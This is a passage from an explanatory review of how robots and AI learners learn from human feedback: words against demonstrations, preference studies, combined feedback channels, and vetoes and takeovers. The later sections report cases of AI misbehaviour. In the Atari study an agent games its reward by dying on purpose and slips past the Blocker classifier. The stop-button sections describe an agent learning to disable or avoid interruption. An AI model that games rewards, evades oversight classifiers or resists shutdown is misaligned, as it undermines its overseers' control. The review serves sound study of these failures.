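A teacher could also perform the task instead of using words. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, compared teaching by language with teaching by demonstration, using a version of the shape-collecting game in which every shape was worth either +1 or −1. A rule about the shape's colour, its outline and whether it was solid or hollow determined its value. After each round, some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the level as the learner watched. At the end, learners said whether each of the eight possible shapes was good or bad.

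In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, learners taught with words got more of the eight right, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. A rule such as "solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones" takes one sentence to state, but a learner watching a demonstration sees only which shapes the teacher picks up and has to guess why. Learners taught by demonstration tended to settle on a rule simpler than the real one.

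The second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the colours, outlines and fills from half of the teachers, who could see only which shapes were good and where they were. Demonstrations worked as well as before, since a teacher can collect the good shapes without knowing what they look like to the learner. Teaching with words got much worse, because these teachers had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which gave the learner no information about the next level.

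Whether people teach by demonstration or in words also affects who finds the game hard. For rules of medium complexity, people who taught by demonstration found it easy, but their learners found it hard. When teachers used words and could see the features, both they and their learners found it easy.

Teaching in words therefore requires a vocabulary that teacher and learner share, and the experiment supplied one with three obvious features. A person who wants a robot to stir sauce the way they do may have no words for the movement. Sumers and colleagues note that demonstration remains common in cooking, music and sport.

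### Asking people with paralysis what they want

Typing or speaking may also be less work than comparing options one pair at a time. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested this with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a wheeled robot fetching things for a meal, then said how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay. Each person used three methods, in varying order.

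| Method | What the person did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free language | Commented on each phase of the task, by speech or text | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise choice | Chose the better of two configurations, up to 153 times | Stopped at 30 min |

Participants completed only about 41 of the 153 comparisons before the time limit, or one every 44 seconds. At that rate, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

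They also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload survey that covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Free language scored better than pairwise choice on every scale, but its scores were much closer to those of the ordinary questionnaire. People found free language less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who had just come from the exhausting pairwise session. The questionnaire was also two minutes faster, although someone has to write a new one for every task.

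The pairwise method was especially demanding because it covered every possible pair. Other methods use only the most informative pairs. Shankar and colleagues argue that even these would be too demanding for this group, but they didn't test one.

To turn the comments into robot behaviour, a language model first used a framework from occupational therapy to work out what each person needed and why. It then wrote rules such as "keep a medium distance, but a large one when approaching from the side", and converted them into decision trees. The system did this ten times for each person, and a second language model chose the version with the fewest structural faults. In early trials, converting comments straight into decision trees had caused severe logical errors.

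The participants then reviewed the behaviour the system had planned for them. Most agreed that the speed, distance and frequency of announcements suited them and said they would be willing to use the robot. Three occupational therapists also judged that the plans reflected what people had asked for. This is better evidence than a game score that the system followed people's intent, because the participants had chosen the goals themselves. But they were approving a plan and had not lived with a robot that followed it. The study's 86.7 percent agreement among users measures only how similar their ratings were to each other's, and the perfect score for 42 rules shows only that the decision trees matched the language model's own conclusions.

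The study doesn't establish that free language captured people's wishes better than the other methods. Nobody rated the behaviour the questionnaire would have produced, and the pairwise sessions ended too early to give a complete set of preferences.

Feedback that is easier to give may be less precise. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a study of a robot arm that touches people's bodies, 10 of 11 participants preferred giving feedback as descriptions to using controls that set a magnitude. They found descriptions less tiring, and the researchers thought this justified the loss of precision.

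### Moving the sorting into the learner

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from written or spoken feedback, presents language as an alternative channel for supervising them. One message can judge, correct and explain, and the experiments above partly support using language instead of separate buttons, since ordinary people taught successfully by chatting and ten people with paralysis did so without much effort. But a button also identifies the type of message being sent. With free text, the learner has to infer the type, and the person may not notice when it infers the wrong one.

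Many remarks also belong to more than one kind. *LiveAsset* (2026) examined 331 messages in which programmers corrected an AI coding agent or clarified what they wanted, and 178 of them (53.8 percent) pointed out something wrong with the work. "The button is still blue" is a judgment, probably also a request to change the colour, and perhaps a reminder to check such things in future. The sorting program in the shape-collecting game split messages at punctuation marks and gave each piece a single label, so it would have kept only one of these meanings. Newer systems such as OpenClaw-RL use a language model to sort users' replies, which allows finer distinctions but still leaves the decision to a machine.

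A learner can understand what a person wants and still misjudge how widely to apply it. *RLVF* (2024) found that language models given verbal feedback also applied it to prompts where it was irrelevant. Its training method greatly reduced this but slightly weakened compliance where the feedback did apply.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to separate lasting rules from one-off instructions. When a user corrects a coding agent, a language model classifies the correction as lasting or temporary, and as applying to all work or just one project. The system does not activate a rule if its meaning stays unclear, and the user's current instructions take priority over anything stored. In tests with simulated users on one benchmark, an agent using this system and running on GPT-5.6 Luna went against a user's preferences in 34.7 percent of rounds, compared with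 73.6 percent for the best rival memory system. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 68.8 percent. The paper acknowledges that ambiguous corrections remain hard to interpret.

Sorting errors don't explain all of these violations. In a separate test based on one programmer's history, the researchers wrote the rules by hand and gave them to six models, so the models had nothing to sort. The models complied with only 55 percent of the preferences that applied. Giving them only the relevant rules made no difference, but when the system also checked the work against explicit criteria, compliance rose to 70.1 percent.

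Sometimes the message itself contains too little information. People Sharma and colleagues interviewed said it was hard to explain why an answer was wrong, and a sorting program can't recover a reason the person never gave. The robot-learning method in *Masked IRL* (2025) uses demonstrations to clarify vague instructions, and uses the instructions to work out which parts of a demonstration matter.

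Designers can keep free text and still let people control the sorting. They could add a choice between "just this once" and "from now on", like the two buttons the mushroom guides used. Or they could show people how the system has interpreted a comment before it acts, as Shankar and colleagues did when they asked participants to review the robot's planned behaviour. Both add a step, but a person who sees "avoid pink squares" on the screen can correct that interpretation before the next round.

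## Demonstrations, corrections and ratings given to the same learner

Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might guide it through the whole movement once, push it aside when it later moves toward a laptop, and rate its next attempt. If each kind of message has its own channel, the robot doesn't have to work out which kind it has received, unlike a learner reading free text. But it still has to combine a movement, a push and a number into one estimate of what the person wants.

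### Treating every message as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed interpreting every message as a choice among options. For each channel, the learner needs a set of options the person could have chosen and a rule that links each option to some robot behaviour. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the movements the person could have shown. In a correction, they are all the pushes the person could have given, and each push is linked to the route the arm would take if its path bent smoothly to include that push.

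The model assumes that people tend to choose options that stand for better behaviour:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here *c* is the option the person chose, ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for, and *r* is the reward function the person has in mind. The sum runs over all the options *c*′. As in the model of the mushroom guides, a higher β (beta) means that people pick the best option more reliably, and when β is 0 they choose at random. The usual RLHF model of comparisons is a special case with two options. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the choice.

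Suppose the arm is about to pass over the laptop. The learner assigns equal probability to the person wanting as much distance as possible and to the person being happy with 10 cm.

| What the person does | Reward if further is better | Reward if 10 cm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes the arm 10 cm aside | 1 | 1 |
| Pushes the arm 20 cm aside | 2 | 0 |

The person pushes the arm 10 cm, and β is 1. If further is better, the probability of this push is e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e²), or about 0.24, because a longer push would have been better still. If 10 cm is best, the probability is e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.58. The learner is now 70 percent sure that 10 cm is best.

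But perhaps a shelf stopped the person from pushing any further. Their only options were then to do nothing or to push 10 cm, and pushing was better under either reward function. The push therefore gives the learner no evidence about which one is right, and it should have stayed at 50 percent. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody shows the person a list of options, the learner has to assume one, and a wrong assumption can lead it to the wrong reward.

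To interpret a thumbs-down, the learner has to guess what the person was comparing the robot's behavior with. People seem to judge a learner against their expectations, as the experiment with "bad" and "good" virtual dogs suggested. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat approval as a choice of what the robot did, and disapproval as a choice of what the person had expected it to do. Suppose the arm passes 10 cm from the laptop and gets a thumbs-down from someone who expected 20 cm. The probability of a thumbs-down is 0.73 if further is better and 0.27 if 10 cm is best, so a learner that started at 50 percent becomes 73 percent sure that further is better. If it wrongly assumes the person expected the arm to go straight over the laptop, both probabilities are 0.27 and its estimate stays at 50 percent.

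The learner combines channels by multiplying the probabilities. After a 20 cm push, it would assign a 76 percent probability to further being better, and the thumbs-down from the person who expected 20 cm would raise this to about 90 percent. Multiplying treats the two messages as independent evidence. Someone who misjudges the distance to the laptop might push too far and then press thumbs-down for the same reason, and the learner would count one mistake twice.

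Researchers still use this approach. For instance, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to model several kinds of feedback.

### When one channel is less reliable than another

Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining channels allows a different β for each channel, but many systems use the same value for all of them. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied what happens when that value is wrong.

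The higher the β a learner assumes, the more it trusts a mistaken correction. In the laptop example, suppose 10 cm is best but the person's hand slips and pushes the arm 20 cm. The learner becomes 53 percent sure that further is better if it assumes a β of 0.1, 76 percent sure with a β of 1, and 99 percent sure with a β of 5.

Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations on grids of coloured squares, in which a simulated person gave feedback through demonstrations, comparisons and a stop button. One learner always set β to 1. Another first estimated β by collecting feedback on known goals and measuring how often the simulated person chose badly. The second learner did much better when the feedback was very unreliable.

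Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, their true reward function fits their choices as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes, so a low value only makes the learner less certain. But if the person chooses badly, the probability the learner gives to the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available.

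The best channel to use also depends on β. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative at the start and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order doesn't hold for unreliable people. Comparisons gave more information than demonstrations when β was low, even if β was the same for both channels. A person with a low β chooses almost at random among all possible movements, so their demonstration is usually uninformative. In a comparison, the robot picks the two options and can make sure the answer will be useful.

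The researchers then tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by adding slippery controls. Estimating β helped the learner with demonstrations, and helped most when the learner could choose which channel to ask for. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study shows that unequal reliability matters when it exists, but it doesn't establish which channel is less reliable in ordinary use, because the researchers created the inequality.

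A single number also can't describe every kind of error. In the simulations, estimating β didn't help with people who consistently overestimated or underestimated the chance of a good outcome. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), whose title refers to the formula's mathematical form, argues that current models of human feedback are too simple.

### Six simulated channels

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. In six of the environments, simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah and Humanoid had to learn to move. In another, a robot arm had to sweep an object into place, and the other three involved driving in traffic.

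For each environment, the researchers collected clips of up to 50 steps from programs at various stages of training, so the clips ranged from clumsy to expert. Simulated teachers then gave feedback according to fixed rules.

| Type | What the simulated teacher gave | What the reward model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip | Predict the score |
| Comparison | Which of two clips earned more reward | Give that clip the higher total |
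| Demonstration | A clip of a trained expert program | Score it above random behaviour |
| Correction | The expert's attempt from the point where a weaker clip began | Score it above the weaker clip |
| Description | The average reward for a cluster of similar states and actions | Predict that reward |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two clusters had the higher reward | Score that cluster higher |

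Each dataset contained 10,000 clips or clusters. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type, then trained a new agent on each model's scores and measured how much of the environment's real reward it earned. They repeated this with five datasets.

Four of the six types fit the idea of a choice among options well, but ratings do not. In the paper's version of the formula, every score from 1 to 10 stands for the same clip, which would make all ten scores equally likely. The researchers avoided this by training the model to predict the score directly. Demonstrations and corrections came from the same expert clips and differed only in the alternative, which was random behaviour for a demonstration and a weaker attempt for a correction.

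Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best in Swimmer. Other feedback types often matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF. In three environments, agents trained on some types did as well as the expert programs, but in others, such as Ant and Swimmer, they did much worse than agents trained on the real reward.

The researchers also added errors to the feedback. In HalfCheetah, descriptions were more robust to these errors than the other types of feedback. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final agent, especially when the feedback consisted of corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors made the model learn less from pairs of clips that were nearly the same and more from pairs that clearly differed.

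A rating compressed 50 steps into one of ten scores, and the reward model had to infer which steps accounted for the score. A description gave the exact average reward for a small group of similar moments. To provide the same information, a person would have to say something like "when the front leg is at this angle and moving at this speed, pushing this hard is worth 0.8" 10,000 times. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people. The results therefore don't show that people should describe instead of rate.

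The comparison under noise has a similar weakness, because errors that are equal by its formulas may not be equally common in people. The size of the errors depended on the ten-point scale for ratings and on the range of rewards across clusters for descriptions. For demonstrations, the program randomly shifted the recorded positions and movements.

### A reward model can be wrong and still useful

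Metz and colleagues also checked how closely each reward model's scores followed the real reward. In the environments with moving bodies, most types of feedback produced models that followed it closely, but models trained on demonstrations and corrections followed it less closely. Agents trained on some of the less accurate models still did well, and in Humanoid they came close to the experts. In Ant, the agents performed poorly even though the models followed the real reward closely.

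A reward model can match the real reward poorly and still train an agent to behave well. Suppose the real reward is the distance a simulated body walks, and the reward model gives 1 to anything that looks like the expert and 0 to everything else. A body that staggers for two metres and one that falls over at once both score 0, so the scores correlate poorly with distance. But an agent that maximises them learns to walk like the expert.

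The opposite problem arises when a reward model is accurate about all the clips in its dataset but overvalues an odd movement that appears in none of them. An agent in training may find that movement and repeat it. Metz and colleagues note that their reward models are reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips they learned from. Testing a reward model on stored examples is therefore a poor substitute for training an agent and watching what it does.

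### Averaging the six models

If each channel has different weaknesses, combining them might cancel some of the errors. Metz and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all six reward models. In another version, they used several models for each feedback type and gave a type less weight at moments where its models' scores differed more.

In HalfCheetah, combining all six feedback types worked as well as the best single type and significantly better than the average of the six used alone. In Walker2d, the combination was no better than that average, and sometimes worse. Early experiments suggested that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six.

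An average can fail if one model is badly wrong and gives large scores. For example, if five models give walking a 1 and hopping a 0, while the sixth gives walking a 0 and hopping a 10, the average is about 0.8 for walking and 1.7 for hopping. Reducing the weight of uncertain models helps only if the bad model is uncertain. Models trained on the same misleading feedback can agree and all be wrong. Metz and colleagues also suspect that their own measure of uncertainty was not accurate enough.

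### A robot arm that people guide, push and rank

A designer can also train one reward model on all the feedback. Mehta and Losey did this with a real robot arm in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). A person demonstrates the task by holding the arm and moving it through the motions, corrects the robot by pushing the arm during part of a movement, and states a preference by ranking movements the robot has made.

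The learner assumes that whatever the person shows is better than similar movements they didn't show. After a demonstration, the learner generates slightly different versions of the person's path and trains the reward model to score the original above them. After a correction, it trains the model to score the corrected stretch above both the robot's original movement and small variations of the correction. A ranking provides only the order of the movements the person saw. The robot then plans the path with the highest score, without the long trial and error of reinforcement learning.

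The learner assumes that these variations are the set of options, and that assumption can be wrong here too. If someone's hand shakes while guiding the arm, they may have wanted one of the smoother paths nearby, but the model learns to score those paths lower.

Mehta and Losey first tested the method with simulated people, who gave six pieces of feedback to teach the arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences worked better than six of any one type or three each of any two. The combination did about as well as a method that was based on Jeon and colleagues' formula and was given the task's important features in advance.

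Among the other versions, those that used corrections without preferences performed best. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing. The simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the robot updated its model, but gave each correction after seeing what the robot had learned so far. Part of the benefit therefore came from being able to respond to the robot's mistakes, which people could also do through other channels.

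Fifteen people then taught the real arm, five on each of three tasks: keeping a cup close to the table, staying away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each person used four learning methods, in varying order, and gave each six pieces of feedback. Two of the other methods learned from demonstrations, one by copying them and the other by inferring a reward from them. A third, originally developed for Atari games, used two demonstrations and four preferences.

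The researchers measured how far the robot's final movement fell short of the ideal one. The combined method did significantly better than all three alternatives at staying away from the person. On the other two tasks, it significantly beat the Atari method and the method that inferred a reward, but not the one that copied demonstrations. Participants also thought it learned the task better than the others. They didn't find it significantly easier to teach, and they gave all four methods similar ratings for how much they liked giving different types of feedback.

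The study shows that people can teach a robot arm through three channels in about ten minutes. It is weaker evidence that using three channels helped, because the four methods also used different learning algorithms. Only the simulations compared the same algorithm with one, two and three channels. Participants had to divide their feedback evenly among the channels, so the results don't show which ones they would have chosen.

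With the two methods that learned from demonstrations, people could choose to correct only part of the robot's movement. They kept demonstrating the whole task instead, because after two demonstrations the robot's behaviour was still far from what they wanted. A correction channel may be of little use until the robot is nearly right, and a simulated teacher that always gives two corrections would not show this.

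### How real people use the channels

In the simulations by Metz and colleagues, a rating always reflects how much reward a clip earned, whereas people in Sophie's Kitchen sometimes used rewards to say "keep trying" or "use the bowl next". Metz and colleagues also tried basing ratings on how far a clip fell short of an expert's expectations, which is closer to how people judge, but in most of their environments this gave nearly the same result as using total reward.

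Unlike some people, a simulated teacher also always gives feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people judged a robot in virtual reality using two feedback buttons. Four gave no feedback, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, compared human ratings with simulated ones. Eight people rated 100 clips in one or both of two simulated robot tasks and chose how many rating levels to use. They used between 4 and 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards. Agents trained on these ratings still did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

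That is reassuring about simulated ratings, at least for a learner designed to use only their order. But the test scored the agent by the task's own reward, so it couldn't show whether the agent had learned any other preferences behind the ratings. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a review of preference-based methods proposed from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them on people other than themselves.

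Recent studies have given real people more than one channel, though often with restrictions. In *QuickLAP* (2025), participants corrected a simulated robot arm with a hand controller and explained aloud why. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to teach preferences the researchers had set, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. In the physical robot test, the researchers combined these corrections with demonstrations by experts, so nobody had to use both channels.

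*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) gave people a freer choice. Participants designed the signals a small robot would use while helping them find things in a room, for example to show that it was searching. They could either pick their favourite from sets of three suggestions or search through the possibilities themselves, and they decided for themselves what made a signal good.

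People may also need help to use a channel well. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tested three ways for a robot arm to request demonstrations: with no context, after showing what it had learned so far, or after explaining in words which feature of the task it was unsure about. According to the paper, simulations can measure the value of a well-aimed demonstration but not whether a person can give one in response to the robot's request.

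### What each channel costs a person

Metz and colleagues gave every type of feedback the same number of clips or clusters, but some types would take people longer than others. A rating requires watching one clip, a comparison requires watching two, and a demonstration requires doing the task. At the pace of the person who trained OpenAI's backflip agent, 10,000 comparisons would take about 11 hours.

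Some researchers assume how much effort each channel takes without measuring it. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), which presents a method for planning when a robot should ask for help, assumes that a comparison takes a person 20 units of effort and a demonstration 50, 100 or 200, depending on how hard the person finds teaching.

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured some of these burdens in an online study of 144 people. Half worked on Lunar Lander. They flew the spacecraft themselves, rated a video of a landing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, and marked the best part of a video with a slider. The other half did similar tasks with photo captions.

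Marking the best part took the longest in both tasks, and people found it the most frustrating and mentally demanding. In Lunar Lander, people took longer to choose between two videos than to fly the spacecraft, and they were less confident in their answers. They liked flying best in that task, but in the captioning task they preferred giving a thumbs up or down to writing a caption.

These results contradict the common assumption that comparing is easier than demonstrating, at least when a demonstration takes only a few key presses. Guiding a heavy robot arm may well be harder. Koppol and colleagues measured effort and confidence but did not test whether the flights would have taught a learner to land.

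Jeon and colleagues suggest that a learner could also learn from a person's choice of channel. For example, if someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, stopping was probably the better response. But people may also choose a channel because it takes less effort, or keep demonstrating because the robot isn't yet good enough to correct. A learner that ignored these reasons could misinterpret the choice as a preference about the task.

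## Vetoes and takeovers

A person who stops a machine has usually seen something they didn't want, but the stop doesn't show what it was. Suppose a self-driving car starts to change lanes and its safety driver blocks the move. Changing lanes may always be wrong on that stretch of road, or it may be wrong only now because a motorcycle is alongside. It may also be safe, and the driver would just have waited. The car should learn different things from the first two cases, and it may not need to learn anything from the third.

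The car can learn more from a takeover than from a veto, because it can record how the driver steers. But a driver who grabs the wheel in a hurry may not steer well.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person veto the actions of programs learning to play Atari games. They made the veto less ambiguous by reserving it for catastrophes, which they defined as actions the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The overseer had to let bad but harmless play continue.

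Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. The overseer could prevent all of them at the last moment and so didn't need to play well. The procedure had four steps:

1. The game runs slowly, and the overseer checks each action the agent proposes.
2. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer blocks it. The program carries out a safe action instead and gives the agent a penalty in place of the game's reward.
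3. After 4.5 hours, the researchers pause the game and train a classifier, which they call the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set it to block some safe actions rather than miss a dangerous one.
4. The Blocker replaces the person for good, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
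| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | Over 10,000, or 1 per 200 frames | 1 per 10,000 frames |

Each block was also an evaluation, because it came with a penalty. To test whether the penalty alone was enough, Saunders and colleagues trained other agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from carrying them out. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely.

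In Pong, the penalty for a catastrophe was larger than anything the agent could win, so it never gained by causing one. Yet an agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old lesson as it learns new ones. The attempts ended only when they switched off the agent's learning and made it always take its preferred action. The veto therefore remained necessary even after the agent had learned from it.

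The researchers didn't try blocking without a penalty, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty helped. The penalty caused a problem in Space Invaders. After the overseer blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it got no penalties. The overseer therefore had no chance to block shots at the other two barriers, and the researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

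Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying. If it lost a life at the right moment, it could replay part of Level 1, where points were easier to get than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate to a twentieth.

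Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

time = seconds per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The figure is low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. If the agent had already been careful and attempted one only every 100,000 steps, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Teaching a classifier about rare mistakes through vetoes therefore takes a long time.

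### Copying a takeover or learning from its timing

In a takeover, the learner can also use what the person did. For example, when a small racing car drifts towards a wall, its supervisor might take the controls, steer it back to the middle of the track and let it continue. One method, HG-DAgger, treats the supervisor's steering as a demonstration to copy. This teaches the car to recover from a drift but not to avoid drifting.

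Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, also used the timing of the takeover. Their method labels the last stretch before a takeover as bad and everything before that as good enough. The learner gives every action a cost and tries to satisfy three conditions:

- Actions labelled good enough should cost no more than 0.
- Actions labelled bad should cost more than 0.
- In a takeover, the supervisor's action should cost less than any alternative.

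If the learner gives a cost of 0.4 to an action the supervisor let pass, its error is 0.4, and training lowers that cost. The car only has to drive well enough that nobody needs to step in, so it can steer differently from the supervisor. Silence counts as approval here, whereas TAMER learned nothing when its trainer did nothing. Treating silence as approval is only reasonable if the supervisor is watching.

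The designer also has to decide how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15, because the car planned 15 steps ahead. They then had one expert train a real one-tenth-scale car to turn a sharp corner.

| Method | Expert's samples before the car stopped crashing | All samples | Jerkiness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying whole demonstrations | Still crashing after 1,680 | 1,680 | 0.0090 |
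| Copying takeovers | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Takeovers and their timing | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

The car that learned only by copying takeovers stopped crashing soonest, but most of its examples were sudden recoveries, and it ended up weaving. The car that also learned from the timing of the takeovers drove almost as smoothly as a person. The faster method in this test was less faithful to what the expert wanted, but in simulation, using the timing was both faster and more faithful. In the simulations, the learner also saw too few of its own mistakes if the supervisor intervened at every small fault, and got too little feedback if the supervisor hardly ever intervened.

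### Treating a takeover as a penalty

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) ignore the possibility that the person is showing the right action. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last second instead of avoiding the situation.

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, gives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that makes this penalty certain two steps later has a value of −0.81, and one that makes it certain ten steps later has a value of about −0.35. The learner can therefore work out how far back the trouble began, which Spencer and colleagues had to decide in advance. It keeps the person's actions as experience but can find better ones.

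With a person supervising, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes, including resets, and then succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95 percent success. The person's supervision was its only source of reward in both tasks.

Luo and colleagues also ran simulations with experts of varying skill. In the table, 100 is the score of a good reference program.

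| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | Copying takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 90 | 88 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 110 | 109 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 12 |

The comparison favours RLIF because the simulated expert followed a different takeover rule for each learner. With RLIF, it usually stepped in when a separate value estimate was clearly higher for its own action than for the learner's, and that estimate could be good even when the expert performed badly. With the copying method, it stepped in when the learner's action differed too much from its own. The first rule is plausible, since people can often spot a mistake they couldn't fix, but it gave RLIF a source of good judgment that the other learner lacked.

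When takeovers came at random, RLIF's average score on the pen task fell from 78 to 35. This is a problem if people take over for reasons unrelated to the robot's performance. For example, if a supervisor takes over because it's time for a break, the robot receives a reward of −1 for whatever it was doing.

### Takeovers with a separate grade

HIL-SERL, a later robot-learning system by some of the same researchers, grades the robot with a classifier instead of by takeovers. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier for each task to judge from camera images whether the robot had finished. The robot gets a reward only when the classifier detects success, and in some tasks it gets a small penalty for using its gripper. Collecting the examples for the classifier takes about five minutes.

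In HIL-SERL, a person supervises the robot with a 3D mouse and can take over at any time. The system stores the person's actions both with the initial demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. The learner samples equally from the two stores, so it trains on the person's actions often but doesn't have to copy them. It can abandon a clumsy correction if another approach leads to success sooner.

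Robots trained with HIL-SERL learned to install computer parts, assemble a shelf and flip an object in a pan, among other tasks. They reached 100 percent success on every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The hardest task, fitting a timing belt, took six hours. Robots that learned by imitation succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. On most tasks, both methods had about the same number of takeovers to learn from.

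The researchers also tried training without takeovers on three tasks, using ten times the usual number of demonstrations.

| Task | With takeovers | Without takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 100% | 48% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 100% | 0% |
| Flipping an object | 100% | 100% |

Takeovers clearly helped with the first two tasks, which require constant small adjustments. Flipping an object is too quick for a person to correct midway.

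Takeovers can distort what the robot learns even when the person gives no grade. The researchers advise against long takeovers that finish the task, because they make the robot overestimate how well things are going, especially early in training. Presumably the robot learns to expect success from the position it was in when the person took over, although only the person could have succeeded from there.

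Newer systems use takeovers in other ways. In its survey of recent work, *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes one system that learns recovery from human corrections in long tasks and another that uses takeovers to steer a large pretrained model away from unwanted movements. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the robot's value estimates around the actions people chose. *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that most of these systems still need someone to watch the robot, decide when to step in and produce the correction. It gives those jobs to a second learning program and keeps the human takeover as a fallback.

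### Learning to avoid the stop button

RLIF trains a robot to avoid takeovers. This is harmless in the peg task because the robot can't reach the mouse the person uses to take over, so it can avoid a takeover only by doing the job well. A machine with more options might find another way. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of an agent that disables its stop button because interruptions reduce its reward.

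This can happen even without an explicit penalty. In their main example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more important job of going outside to fetch more. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The person doesn't object to the robot going outside, but the robot may learn to stay indoors.

Whether it does depends on the learning rule. In a simplified version, sorting is worth 0.6. Going outside earns nothing immediately, but carrying in a box on the next step earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, going outside is worth 0.9, so the robot should go. If it rains, the person forces the robot to take the action "stop", which earns 0.

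Q-learning values going outside by the best action available afterwards. That is still "carry a box", whether or not the person lets the robot do it, so the estimate stays at 0.9. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the robot actually takes next:

| Method | Dry day | Rainy day | Average | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 | Going outside |
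| Sarsa | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.45 | Sorting boxes |

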